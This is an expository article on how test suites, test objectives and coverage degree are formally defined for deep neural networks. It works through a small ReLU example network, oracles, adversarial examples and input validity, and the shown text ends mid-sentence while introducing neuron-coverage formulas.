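# Formal definitions of test suites, test objectives and coverage degree for deep neural networks

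## Background: program coverage and the parts of a neural network

Test coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. The tester lists what the tests should do, such as run each statement of the program, and reports the fraction of the list that they achieved. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that several demanding safety standards use coverage as a means of assessment, and that the guidance for avionics software applies a strict form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), to the most critical applications.

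Since 2017 researchers have applied the scheme to deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes less from written instructions than from many numbers fitted to data during training. The terms are almost unchanged. A test suite is a finite set of tests, a test objective is one thing that the tests should bring about, and the coverage degree is the fraction of the objectives that the suite satisfies. The objectives had to be new, and they concern which of the network's internal units respond to an input and how strongly.

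### Statement coverage on a small program

For example, suppose a program prints the postage for a parcel of weight w. The postage is 5, plus 3 if the parcel is heavier than 10.

```
1   read w
2   fee = 5
3   if w > 10 then
4       fee = fee + 3
5   print fee
```

The program has five statements, one per line, including the condition in line 3. A test with w = 4 runs every line except line 4, so the statement coverage of a suite with only this test is 4/5, or 80%. Adding a second test with w = 12, which runs all five lines, raises the coverage to 100%. Each statement counts only once, no matter how many tests run it.

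The test w = 12 would have reached 100% on its own, so a larger suite does not always have higher coverage. *Structural Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, gives another example, a C function of 18 statements that turns encoded web text back into plain text. A suite of three strings runs 17 of the statements (94%), while a single string that contains one valid and one invalid code runs all 18. Coverage also depends on the unit counted. When the chapter counts blocks of code instead of statements, the same three strings reach 10 of 11 blocks (91%).

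Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, define the statement coverage criterion using a flow graph, a diagram in which nodes are pieces of code and arrows are possible transfers of control. Each run of the program traces a path from the begin node to the end node. A set of paths satisfies the criterion if and only if every node lies on at least one of them. In the postage program, w = 4 traces the path 1-2-3-5 and w = 12 traces 1-2-3-4-5, and no other path exists. Larger programs often contain dead code, lines that no input can reach, in which case no test suite can achieve 100% statement coverage.

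Counting statements is useful because tests cannot reveal a fault in a statement until one of them runs it. However, running a faulty statement may not reveal the fault. For example, one line in the textbook's function multiplies the first of two hexadecimal digits by 16. If the programmer typed 6 by mistake, a test whose first digit is 0 would run the faulty line and still get the right answer, since 6 times 0 and 16 times 0 are both 0.

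### From a stopping rule to a degree

Statement coverage is one instance of a *test adequacy criterion*, a notion that goes back to the mid-1970s. According to Zhu and colleagues, Goodenough and Gerhart argued then that the central question of software testing was what a test must do to count as thorough. Their answer was that a good criterion should be *reliable*, meaning that all suites which satisfy it give the same verdict on the program, and *valid*, meaning that for every error some suite which satisfies it can reveal the error. If a program passed a suite that satisfied such a criterion, it would be proved correct. Researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion meets both conditions, and the field turned to criteria that a tester can actually apply. Coverage criteria came out of this change, and nobody designed them to prove a program correct.

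In its older form a criterion is a stopping rule. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, describes it as a set of rules for determining whether sufficient testing has taken place, and proposes axioms for such rules. Formally, a stopping rule is a function C with three arguments, the program p, its specification s and the test set t, and its value is either true or false:

$$C(p, s, t) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

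The value *true* means that t is adequate for testing p against s. For the postage program and statement coverage, C is false for the test set {4} and true for {4, 12}. Statement coverage does not use the specification, because the list of statements comes from the program alone. C takes the specification as an argument because other criteria derive their objectives from it. For example, a tester working from the postage tariff might require a parcel of weight exactly 10, the limit in the tariff, although no line of the program corresponds to that weight in particular.

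A yes-or-no rule treats a suite that misses one statement in a thousand like a suite that misses half of them. Zhu and Hall (1993), in *Test data adequacy measurement*, therefore define a criterion as a function whose value is a degree of adequacy, and the 1997 survey fixes the range of that degree:

$$C(p, s, t) \in [0, 1]$$

The greater the number, the more adequate the testing. On this definition {4} has degree 0.8 and {4, 12} has degree 1.

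Each form converts into the other. A stopping rule is a degree that takes only the values 0 and 1. Conversely, given a degree M, a tester can choose a threshold r and call a test set adequate exactly when M(p, s, t) ≥ r. With r = 0.8 the tester of the postage program may stop after the input 4, but with r = 1 the tester must go on. The definition does not specify how to choose r. In practice the objectives still open are often more useful than the number. If line 4 is unexecuted, for example, the tester can work out what kind of parcel to try next. *Structural Testing* recommends treating a criterion largely as a heuristic for finding further tests.

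The degree does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. The set {4, 12} has degree 1 even if the program prints the wrong postage both times, so testers have to check the answers separately. The clause "the greater, the more adequate" is a stipulation about how to read the degree, not a finding about faults. Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relation between a criterion and the reliability of software that passes the test remains unclear.

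*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) adapts the definition by replacing the program with a network and the specification with a set of test objectives. The value is still a number between 0 and 1. A specification of postage fits in a sentence, but nobody can write down in full what makes a picture a picture of a dog, which is a reason for using a network. The objectives therefore have to come from somewhere else, and in most of the criteria they come from the network's structure.

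### Layers, neurons and activation patterns

Statements are not a useful structure to cover in a neural network, because almost any input runs nearly all of the code that evaluates the network. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that control flow is not sufficient to represent what the network learned in training. The values of the network's neurons, however, differ from one input to the next.

A *feedforward* network computes its output in stages called layers, and values pass only from each layer to the next. Sun and colleagues number the layers from 1 to K. Layer 1 is the input layer and holds the input, a vector of real numbers. Layer K is the output layer, and the layers in between are the *hidden layers*. Layer k has $s_k$ neurons, and they write $n_{k,l}$ for the l-th neuron of layer k.

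Every hidden neuron has two values, u before its activation function and v after it. The value before activation is a weighted sum of what the preceding layer passes on:

$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_{h=1}^{s_{k-1}} w_{k-1,h,l} \cdot v_{k-1,h}$$

Here $w_{k-1,h,l}$ is the *weight* on the connection from the h-th neuron of layer k−1 to the l-th neuron of layer k, and the constant $b_{k,l}$ is the *bias* of the receiving neuron. Training sets the weights and biases; during testing they stay as they are. The activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which lets a value of zero or more through and replaces a negative value by 0:

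$$v_{k,l} = \max(0,\, u_{k,l})$$

An input neuron has only a value v, which is the corresponding number in the input, and an output neuron has only a value u, because no activation function is applied to it. In a classifier, each output neuron stands for one class, and the *label* that the network assigns to an input is the index of the output neuron with the largest value.

ReLU acts like an if-statement (if the value is negative, replace it by 0), so each hidden neuron has something like a branch. Let $u_{k,l}[x]$ and $v_{k,l}[x]$ be a hidden neuron's values before and after activation when the network's input is x. Sun and colleagues give the neuron a sign, written $\text{sign}(n_{k,l}, x)$, which is +1 if these two values are equal and −1 if they differ. They are equal exactly when $u_{k,l}[x]$ is zero or more. A neuron with sign +1 is called *active* on x, while one with sign −1 is inactive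 and outputs 0.

The *activation pattern* of an input is the list of the signs of all hidden neurons on that input. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compares it with the execution path of a program. An execution path records the outcome of each condition the program reaches, and an activation pattern records whether each ReLU is active. However, a program skips the code on the branch not taken, while a network evaluates every neuron on every input, and an inactive neuron adds nothing to the sums in the next layer.

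### The example network

Sun and colleagues illustrate their definitions on a network small enough to check by hand. It has four layers: two input neurons, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and an output layer. All biases are 0, and the weights into the two hidden layers are

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 3 & -1 \\ -7 & 6 & 4 \\ 1 & -5 & 9 \end{bmatrix}$$

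Each row of a weight matrix corresponds to the neuron a connection leaves, and each column to the neuron it enters. For example, the first column of W1 holds 4 and 1, the weights on the connections from the two inputs to $n_{2,1}$. Sun and colleagues give no weights for the output layer, so we cannot compute a label, but the signs of the six hidden neurons do not depend on those weights.

Let the input be x1 = (0, 1). The values before activation in layer 2 are

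- $u_{2,1} = 4 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$
- $u_{2,2} = 0 \cdot 0 + (-2) \cdot 1 = -2$
- $u_{2,3} = (-1) \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$

ReLU keeps the two 1s and turns −2 into 0, so layer 2 has the signs + − + and passes on the vector (1, 0, 1). Layer 3 receives that vector:

- $u_{3,1} = 2 \cdot 1 + (-7) \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$
- $u_{3,2} = 3 \cdot 1 + 6 \cdot 0 + (-5) \cdot 1 = -2$
- $u_{3,3} = (-1) \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 0 + 9 \cdot 1 = 8$

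The signs of layer 3 are again + − +. The same arithmetic gives the following values and signs for four more inputs, all of which Sun and colleagues use in their examples.

| Input | u in layer 2 | Signs in layer 2 | u in layer 3 | Signs in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | + − + | 3, −2, 8 | + − + |
| x2 = (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | − + − | −14, 12, 8 | − + + |
| x3 = (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | + + − | 0.8, 1.2, −0.4 | + + − |
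| x4 = (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5, −0.2, 0 | + − + | 1, 1.5, −0.5 | + + − |
| x5 = (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 | + + − | −0.8, 2.1, 0.5 | − + + |

Sun and colleagues allow any pair of real numbers as an input. Huang and colleagues reuse the network but scale all inputs to lie between 0 and 1, which would rule out x2 and x5 because they have negative coordinates. Such a restriction can make a test objective impossible to meet, so the input space is as much a part of the example as the weights.

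The five inputs have five different activation patterns, out of 2⁶ = 64 conceivable lists of six signs. Some agree in one layer only. Both x1 and x4 have the signs + − + in layer 2, yet $n_{3,2}$ and $n_{3,3}$ change sign between them. To see how this can happen, write an input as (a, b) and suppose that layer 2 has the signs + − +. The neuron $n_{2,2}$ then contributes nothing, the other two pass on 4a + b and −a + b, and the values before activation in layer 3 reduce to

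$$u_{3,1} = 7a + 3b, \qquad u_{3,2} = 17a - 2b, \qquad u_{3,3} = -13a + 8b$$

The input (0, 1) gives 3, −2 and 8, and the input (0.1, 0.1) gives 1, 1.5 and −0.5, as in the table. Once the signs of a layer are fixed, the next layer's values before activation are a linear function of the input, but they can still change sign. Fixing the signs of all hidden layers makes the whole network linear. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a set of inputs with the same pattern an *activation region* and prove that every such region is convex, meaning that if two inputs lie in it, so does the straight line between them.

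Two entries in the table, $u_{2,2}$ for x3 and $u_{2,3}$ for x4, are exactly 0. The sign function of Sun and colleagues makes both neurons active, because ReLU leaves 0 unchanged. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) has the same rule, with an indicator that equals 1 when the value before activation is at least 0, but in *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) a neuron is active only if that value is strictly positive. Hanin and Rolnick use strict inequalities for both signs, so an input for which the value is 0 at any neuron belongs to no activation region. Similar differences have affected work on linear regions, which are closely related to activation regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists earlier papers in which the chosen definition of a linear region led to inconsistencies.

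The choice doesn't affect the network's output, since a neuron with value 0 passes on 0 under either rule, but it can affect coverage. Under the strict rule, x3 and x4 would both have the signs + − − in layer 2 and + + − in layer 3, so they would share one activation pattern where the table shows two. A randomly drawn input would hardly ever produce an exact zero, because in this network exact zeros occur only along a few rays from the origin. The inputs in the table produce them because their coordinates are round numbers. The two rules differ most at the origin, where every hidden neuron has the value 0 because all biases are 0, so all six are active under Sun and colleagues' definition and none are under the strict rule.

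## Test cases and test suites

The coverage degree measures a test suite against a list of objectives, so it depends on what counts as a member of the suite. Researchers have published two definitions of a test suite, neither of which includes the correct outputs. The definitions agree for some criteria and differ for others.

### Two definitions of a test suite

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues define a test suite as a finite set of inputs:

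$$\mathcal{T} \subseteq D_{L_1}$$

Here $D_{L_1}$ is the input space, which for the example network is the set of all pairs of real numbers. Huang and colleagues instead define a suite as a finite set of tuples of inputs, and call each tuple a test case:

$$\mathcal{T} \subseteq D_1 \times D_1 \times \dots \times D_1$$

$D_1$ is again the input space, and the number of factors depends on the coverage criterion. One factor is enough if each objective, such as activating a given neuron, concerns a single input. If an objective, such as changing a neuron's sign, compares two inputs, there are two factors and every test case is a pair. In both definitions the inputs are vectors of numbers, whereas for a language model the test cases are prompts.

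With one factor, the two definitions are equivalent. With two, they can give different results for the same inputs. Under the set definition, a tester may compare any two members of the suite, so n inputs give n(n−1)/2 unordered pairs. Under the tuple definition, only the listed pairs count. For example, Sun and colleagues compare x3 with x2, x1 with x4, and x2 with x5 in their worked examples. As a set, the suite {x1, x2, x3, x4, x5} has 5·4/2 = 10 pairs, while the suite {(x3, x2), (x1, x4), (x2, x5)} has only 3 pairs from the same five inputs. Every listed pair is also available in the set, so the set satisfies every objective that the list satisfies and may satisfy others. The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the set has 49,995,000 pairs, but the list has only 5,000 if each input appears in one pair.

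Tuples are also ordered. Order does not affect a sign change, which is the same in both directions, but it can matter for other conditions. One condition in the experiments of Sun and colleagues requires a neuron's value before activation to be at least twice as large on the second input as on the first. In the example network, $n_{3,2}$ has the value 2.1 on x5 and 12 on x2. The pair (x5, x2) meets the condition, since 12/2.1 is about 5.7, but (x2, x5) does not. The set definition allows both orders, so n inputs give n(n−1) ordered pairs for such conditions.

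Sun and colleagues apply their own definition loosely. Their search algorithm returns two inputs at a time, and they report the percentage of adversarial examples among all "test pairs in the test suite", which fits the tuple definition better. They also call each of the two inputs a test case, whereas Huang and colleagues would call the pair one test case, so the number of test cases reported for the same pairs can differ by a factor of two.

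### Expected results and oracles

In software engineering, a test case normally includes the correct answer. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, cite a 1990 glossary from the engineers' association IEEE, which defines a test case as input values, execution conditions and expected results developed for a particular objective. A test of the postage program would consist of the weight 12 and the expected fee 8. Neither definition for networks includes an expected result. The execution conditions matter less, because most components that use neural networks are stateless, meaning their output depends only on the current input.

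Coverage does not require expected results, but to find errors the tester needs an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether the output is correct. The natural oracle for a picture is a person. Huang and colleagues represent the person by a function H that scores the classes as the network's function f does, and the network errs on an input x when the two prefer different classes:

$$\arg\max_j f_j(x) \neq \arg\max_j H_j(x)$$

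Asking people is too expensive when an algorithm generates the inputs by the thousand. Sun and colleagues therefore use a finite set X of inputs with known correct labels. A new input x′ passes their oracle if X contains some x such that

$$\|x - x'\|_p \le b \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{F}(x') = \hat{F}(x)$$

where $\hat{F}$ is the label that the network assigns, the left side is a distance, and b is a bound that the tester chooses. The reasoning is that a small change to a picture should not change what it shows. Two inputs that are close but receive different labels are called *adversarial examples*.

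The verdict can depend heavily on b. Suppose X contains x1 = (0, 1) with the correct label A and x4 = (0.1, 0.1) with the correct label B, and the network classifies both correctly. (The labels are invented because the example network has no output weights.) Under the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any coordinate, the new input x′ = (0.1, 0.5) is 0.5 away from x1 and 0.4 away from x4.

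| Bound b | Inputs in X close to x′ | Labels with which x′ passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | none |
| 0.4 | x4 | B |
| 0.5 | x1 and x4 | A or B |

With b = 0.3, the network fails on x′ whatever label it outputs, even though the correct label is unknown. With b = 0.5, it passes with either label. Increasing b can only turn failures into passes. Sun and colleagues call the choice of b problem-specific and plot the number of adversarial examples found at each distance.

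*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* describes a tool, DeepConcolic, that alternates between running the network on inputs and solving constraints to find new inputs. Sun and colleagues split the oracle into two rules. A test input is valid if it lies within b of some input with a known label. It passes if the network gives it the same label as the *nearest* such input. In the example, x4 is nearest, so only B passes, and b determines only whether the test is valid. Increasing b therefore admits more tests and can reveal more failures, the reverse of its effect in the table. The oracle that Huang and colleagues print requires every input in a tuple to lie within b of a correctly labelled input, but it contains no condition on the network's output. It can be used to check validity, but taken literally it would pass every adversarial example close enough to a correctly labelled picture.

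The share of tests that are adversarial also depends on the choice of distance. The DeepConcolic experiments used networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. They measured distance with L∞, with a bound of 0.3, and with L0, the number of changed pixels, with a bound of 100. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the L0 bound allows about 13% of them to change. In suites generated for neuron coverage, 13.93% of the MNIST tests were adversarial under L∞ and 0.53% under L0. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, with 0.79% under L∞ and 5.59% under L0. The oracle alone does not explain these differences, because the tool also used the distance to generate the tests. Even so, a failure percentage is hard to interpret without the distance and the bound.

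All these rules compare the network's output on one picture with its output on another, so if the network mislabels a known picture and makes the same mistake on a nearby one, the nearby picture passes.

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen proposed in the late 1990s, makes such comparisons in a more general form. According to Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, it checks whether a necessary property holds between several inputs and their outputs. If X is now the set of all inputs and Y the set of outputs, a *metamorphic relation* is a set

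$$R \subseteq X^n \times Y^n$$

with n at least 2. The tester chooses one or more source inputs, constructs follow-up inputs from them, runs the program on all of them, and checks whether the inputs and outputs together belong to R.

For the postage program, one such relation is that a heavier parcel never costs less. Let the source input be 4 and the follow-up input be 12. If the programmer had typed `fee - 3` in line 4, the fees would be 5 and 2. This violates the relation, so even a tester who does not know the tariff can tell that the program is faulty. If the programmer had typed `fee + 2`, the fees would be 5 and 7 and the test would pass despite the fault, so satisfying the relation does not prove that a program is correct.

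Huang and colleagues mention a similar test for networks that steer cars, in which adding rain to a road scene should not turn a right turn into a left turn. The oracle based on closeness also has this form. The source is a known picture, the follow-up is a nearby picture, and the required relation is that their labels are equal. Fu and colleagues give a single verdict to the whole sequence of source and follow-up inputs. Metamorphic tests therefore fit the tuple definition, in which the suite records which inputs belong together.

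A *differential* oracle compares several networks on the same input. DeepXplore, an early test generator, searches for inputs on which several networks for the same task disagree. It changes an input to make one network less confident of a class and the others more confident of it. If the input has only one correct label, a disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but not which one. The oracle misses errors that all the networks share. TensorFuzz, another tool in the survey, compares a network with a quantized version of itself, which stores its numbers less precisely. If their outputs differ, quantization has changed the network's behaviour, but the difference doesn't show which output is right.

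Sun and colleagues state that their criteria do not depend on how the tester defines the oracle, so testers can replace the oracle without recomputing the coverage of a fixed suite.

### Test suites and test sets

A test suite differs from the *test set* that machine-learning developers use to evaluate a model. Jöckel and colleagues describe a test set as a sample of labelled data that the developers did not use to build the model and that should represent the conditions in which the model will work. Developers use it to estimate how often the model is right. A requirement might be 99.9% confidence that the model's true accuracy is at least 95%.

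Let the sample be $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$, where $y_i$ is the correct label of $x_i$. The accuracy is the fraction of draws on which the network is right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|\{\,i : \hat{F}(x_i) = y_i\,\}|}{m}$$

An input that occurs twice in the sample counts twice toward accuracy. Suppose a sample of ten contains the input a eight times and the inputs b and c once each, and the network is right only on a. Its accuracy is 8/10, but it would be 1/3 on the set {a, b, c}. The coverage degree is the same for the sample and the set, because an objective counts once no matter how often the tests satisfy it.

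Photographs seldom repeat exactly, but how often each kind appears matters for the same reason. Jöckel and colleagues discuss a component that recognises traffic signs on German roads and warn that a dataset may contain too few snow-covered signs. If snow covers one sign in a hundred, a representative test set of 1,000 pictures has about 10 snow-covered signs. Adding 500 more cannot lower the coverage and might activate neurons that no other picture activates, but the error rate on the enlarged set no longer estimates the error rate on the road.

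The percentage of adversarial examples in a generated suite does not estimate that rate either. Sun and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST, each with at least 97.0% validation accuracy. In the suites they generated for sign-sign coverage, between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial. These figures are compatible because the validation images come from the dataset, whereas an algorithm searched for the test pairs.

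Developers also use a software test suite and a model's test set differently after a failure. A software tester finds the fault behind a failed test and repairs it. Jöckel and colleagues argue that a trained model has no equivalent fault to locate and fix, so if the accuracy is too low, developers have to build a new model. They also need a new test set, because knowledge of the old one could influence the new model and make its accuracy look better than it is.

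A tester can turn any test set into a test suite by removing the labels and repetitions. The reverse requires correct labels and a reason to believe that the inputs are representative.

### Valid and invalid inputs

The definition by Sun and colleagues allows any vector of the right length as a test. For an image classifier, this includes an image of random pixel values. Huang and colleagues restrict each coordinate to values between 0 and 1, which excludes impossible pixel values but still allows random noise.

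Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input *valid* if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. A picture of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal. A digitally altered picture of a dog can be valid even if it looks unrealistic, as long as people recognise the animal. Riccio and Tonella contrast this with ordinary software, where a square root function is supposed to raise an exception for a negative number.

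*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) explains why the difference matters for coverage. An ordinary component typically checks its input first, then runs either its main code or its error code. If the postage program began with such a check, the weight −3 would run only the check and the error message, leaving the statements that compute the fee uncovered. A network has no separate part for invalid inputs, and usually no output that means "error", so noise passes through the same neurons as a photograph and can satisfy the same objectives.

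They measured this on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier in which they count 52 neurons. For each of two generators, they compared the first 100 valid tests with the first 100 invalid ones. For DLFuzz, which adds small amounts of noise to existing images, the valid tests reached a neuron coverage of 0.462 and the invalid ones 0.442, a difference of one neuron. For DeepXplore, the valid tests reached 0.692 and the invalid ones 0.673, but the two groups together reached 0.808, so the invalid tests activated six neurons that the valid tests had not. Part of this increase may come from doubling the number of tests rather than from their being invalid. The similar coverage of the separate groups is stronger evidence that neuron coverage does not distinguish valid tests from invalid ones.

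Dola and colleagues found that, on average, 42% of the tests generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. They assessed validity with a variational autoencoder instead of human judges. This network learns to compress and reconstruct its training images. It reconstructs images unlike the training data poorly, so they counted images with low scores as invalid. They set the cut-off at the score that best separated the training data from a dataset of other things.

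Riccio and Tonella compared this validator, DAIV, with a second validator, SelfOracle, and with 220 human assessors. They ran five generators on MNIST and on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and all but DeepJanus on the large photograph collection ImageNet-1K. Overall, the two validators accepted 84% of the inputs and agreed with people in 78% of cases, but some individual results were much further apart. The table gives the percentage of inputs that each judge accepted. Two people assessed each image, and the human figures, unlike the validators', exclude images on which the two disagreed.

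| Generator and images | DAIV | SelfOracle | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 35% | 35% | 81% |
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 37% | 85% | 100% |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 0% | 1% | 61% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet-1K | 100% | 100% | 60% |

On MNIST, the validators were often too strict. The original digits all have a black background, which DeepXplore and DLFuzz often lighten, but people ignore this change. DeepJanus redraws digits from their outlines, so its house numbers are black and white. They differ from the colour photographs in SVHN but are often still readable. On ImageNet-1K, the validators were too lenient. Sinvad alters images through the internal code of a generative model, and some of its images combined familiar textures into objects that people found meaningless. For digits at least, the 42% reported by Dola and colleagues is therefore probably higher than the share that people would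 reject, although the two studies used different generated images.

A valid input can still produce a false failure if its correct label has changed. The five generators start from an image with a known label and assume that their changes preserve it, so they report a failure whenever the network's answer differs. Riccio and Tonella asked people which label was correct. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, only 38% of the valid inputs had kept the original label on average. Sinvad's house numbers were valid in 90% of cases, but only 9% of the valid ones kept their label, so most of the reported failures were false. DLFuzz, which makes small changes to pixels, preserved the label in 50% of its valid house numbers and 99% of its valid MNIST digits. This suggests that the assumption behind the oracle of Sun and colleagues holds better for clear digits than for blurred ones. Each experiment started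 from one class, the digit 5 or pizza, so the percentages may differ for other classes.

One response is to restrict the inputs that a suite may contain. DeepConcolic's validity rule admits only inputs within a fixed distance of known ones. Dola and colleagues instead build the autoencoder into the generator. Their method changes an input step by step to increase both the generator's original goal and the probability density that the autoencoder assigns to the input. They report that this eliminates invalid tests and produces more valid ones. In effect, the input space shrinks from all vectors to those whose density exceeds a threshold.

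Such a restriction depends on the quality of the validator. Either validator in the table would have excluded nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, including those that people could read. The readable ones are useful tests because they show whether the network correctly classifies digits that look different from its training data. The purpose of testing also matters. Riccio and Tonella consider manipulated pixels more relevant to security testing than to testing ordinary function, because such images seldom occur in use except through camera faults. Pure noise is harder to justify as a test input because it has no correct label. It therefore cannot reveal a misclassification, but it can still raise the coverage degree.

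## Test objectives and when a test satisfies one

Noise can raise the coverage degree because most published objectives concern only neuron values. Huang and colleagues define such an objective as a list of things to cover and a rule for when a test case covers one.

### The objective set and the covering relation

The list is the *objective set*

$$\mathcal{R} = O(\mathcal{N})$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the network and O is a function that produces a finite set of objectives for any network. The rule is the *covering relation* cov(α, t), which is true if the test case t satisfies the objective α and false if it does not. A test suite $\mathcal{T}$ satisfies the whole list if

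$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{R}\ \ \exists t \in \mathcal{T} : \text{cov}(\alpha, t)$$

In words, each objective has at least one test case that satisfies it, and one test case may serve several objectives.

For example, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the six hidden neurons of the example network, and let cov(n, x) hold when neuron n is active on input x. The signs computed earlier determine which neurons each of the five inputs covers.

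| Test case | Objectives it satisfies |
|---|---|
| x1 = (0, 1) | $n_{2,1}$, $n_{2,3}$, $n_{3,1}$, $n_{3,3}$ |
| x2 = (0, −1) | $n_{2,2}$, $n_{3,2}$, $n_{3,3}$ |
| x3 = (0.1, 0) | $n_{2,1}$, $n_{2,2}$, $n_{3,1}$, $n_{3,2}$ |
| x4 = (0.1, 0.1) | $n_{2,1}$, $n_{2,3}$, $n_{3,1}$, $n_{3,2}$ |
| x5 = (0.1, −0.1) | $n_{2,1}$, $n_{2,2}$, $n_{3,2}$, $n_{3,3}$ |

The input x1 leaves $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{3,2}$ open. Adding x2, x3 or x5 satisfies both, while adding x4 satisfies only $n_{3,2}$.

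A neuron on its own is neither true nor false, so it becomes an objective only together with cov. If cov(n, x) held when n is *inactive*, the list would still contain the same six neurons, but x1 would satisfy only $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{3,2}$. Sun and colleagues use a different list in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, made up of pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. The two hidden layers of the example network give 3 · 3 = 9 such pairs, and each test case then consists of two inputs. To define a coverage criterion, one has to choose both O and cov.

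In this definition the objectives depend only on the network, but testers can also take them from the conditions in which the network will be used. For their traffic-sign component, Jöckel and colleagues suggest using factors such as rain and a dirty camera lens, alone or combined. These two factors give four combinations, from a clean lens in dry weather to a dirty lens in rain. The function O would then return the same four objectives for every network. Computing cov would require a record of the conditions in which each picture was taken, whereas for the six neurons running the network is enough.

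### Names for the same notions

The papers on neural networks use several names for an objective. Huang and colleagues call the members of $\mathcal{R}$ test objectives, but their list of symbols describes $\mathcal{R}$ as a set of test conditions. Sun and colleagues also use "test condition" in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, where a "test condition set" is the covering method together with the list of pairs. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* uses "coverage requirement" or "test requirement" instead.

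"Test condition" is confusing here because MC/DC already uses "condition" for a part of a decision. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), a standard on the general concepts of software testing, defines a condition as a Boolean expression without Boolean operators, so "A < B" is a condition but "A and B" is not. Sun and colleagues adapt MC/DC by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. One of their test conditions therefore involves a condition and a decision.

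Both groups use "criterion" in two senses. They define a "test criterion" as a number, the fraction of objectives satisfied, but when they compare criteria, they mean the rules that produce the number. They also use "criterion" interchangeably with "metric". The survey by Huang and colleagues puts its definition of test *adequacy* under the misleading heading "Test Accuracy Criterion".

In software engineering, a *test objective* is closer to a purpose of testing. Jöckel and colleagues cite an IEEE standard that defines it as a set of software features to be measured by comparing actual behaviour with required behaviour. They add that the objective in AI testing is commonly to show a required level of correctness. Activating $n_{3,2}$ corresponds instead to what they call a *test requirement*, a specific element that a test case or set of test cases must cover. This activation involves no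 comparison with required behaviour.

The standard for test processes, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), distinguishes test objectives from coverage. Testers develop test cases to meet test objectives, but they compute coverage as the percentage of *test coverage items* exercised. A coverage item is a measurable attribute of the thing under test, such as an executable statement. The first edition derived test cases from "test conditions", but the second edition dropped that approach because feedback showed that users had trouble understanding the term.

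| Notion | Papers on neural networks | Software testing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | goal | test objective |
| One thing to cover | test objective, test condition, coverage requirement | test requirement, test coverage item |
| Rule for when a test covers it | covering method | no separate term |
| Fraction covered | test criterion, coverage metric | test coverage |

### Objectives as formulas

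Huang and colleagues allow the covering relation to be any rule. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues restrict it by writing each objective as a formula about neuron values. Each formula contains its own covering rule, so a criterion is a set of formulas. The grammar for these formulas has three levels. The letters y and z stand for unknown inputs because x1 to x5 already name particular inputs.

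- An arithmetic expression a is a weighted sum of neuron values plus a constant, $p + c_1 w_1 + \dots + c_m w_m$. Each w is the value of some neuron before or after activation, and p and the weights c are real numbers.
- A Boolean expression e compares such a sum with 0, using one of the signs ≤, <, =, > and ≥. It may join comparisons with "and" (∧), negate them (¬), or count how many expressions in a list are true and compare the count with a whole number q.
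- A requirement r puts a quantifier in front, either "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀), and applies it to one or two inputs, as in ∃y.e.

The arithmetic is *linear* because it never multiplies one neuron value by another. It also has no division, but some conditions on ratios can be rewritten. For example, the earlier condition that a neuron's value at least doubles from the first input to the second becomes, for $n_{3,2}$ and a positive first value,

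$$\exists y,z.\ \big(u_{3,2}[y] > 0 \ \wedge\ u_{3,2}[z] - 2\,u_{3,2}[y] \ge 0\big)$$

On the pair (x5, x2), the left side of the second comparison is 12 − 2 · 2.1 = 7.8.

Counting makes it possible to write objectives about groups of neurons. The following formula requires an input that activates at least two of the three neurons in layer 2:

$$\exists y.\ |\{u_{2,1}[y] \ge 0,\ u_{2,2}[y] \ge 0,\ u_{2,3}[y] \ge 0\}| \ge 2$$

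All five inputs except x2 meet this condition. Counting also replaces the missing "or", since "A or B" means at least one of the two is true.

For neuron coverage, the criterion in which every hidden neuron must be active on some test, the formulas use the fact that a neuron is active exactly when ReLU leaves its value unchanged:

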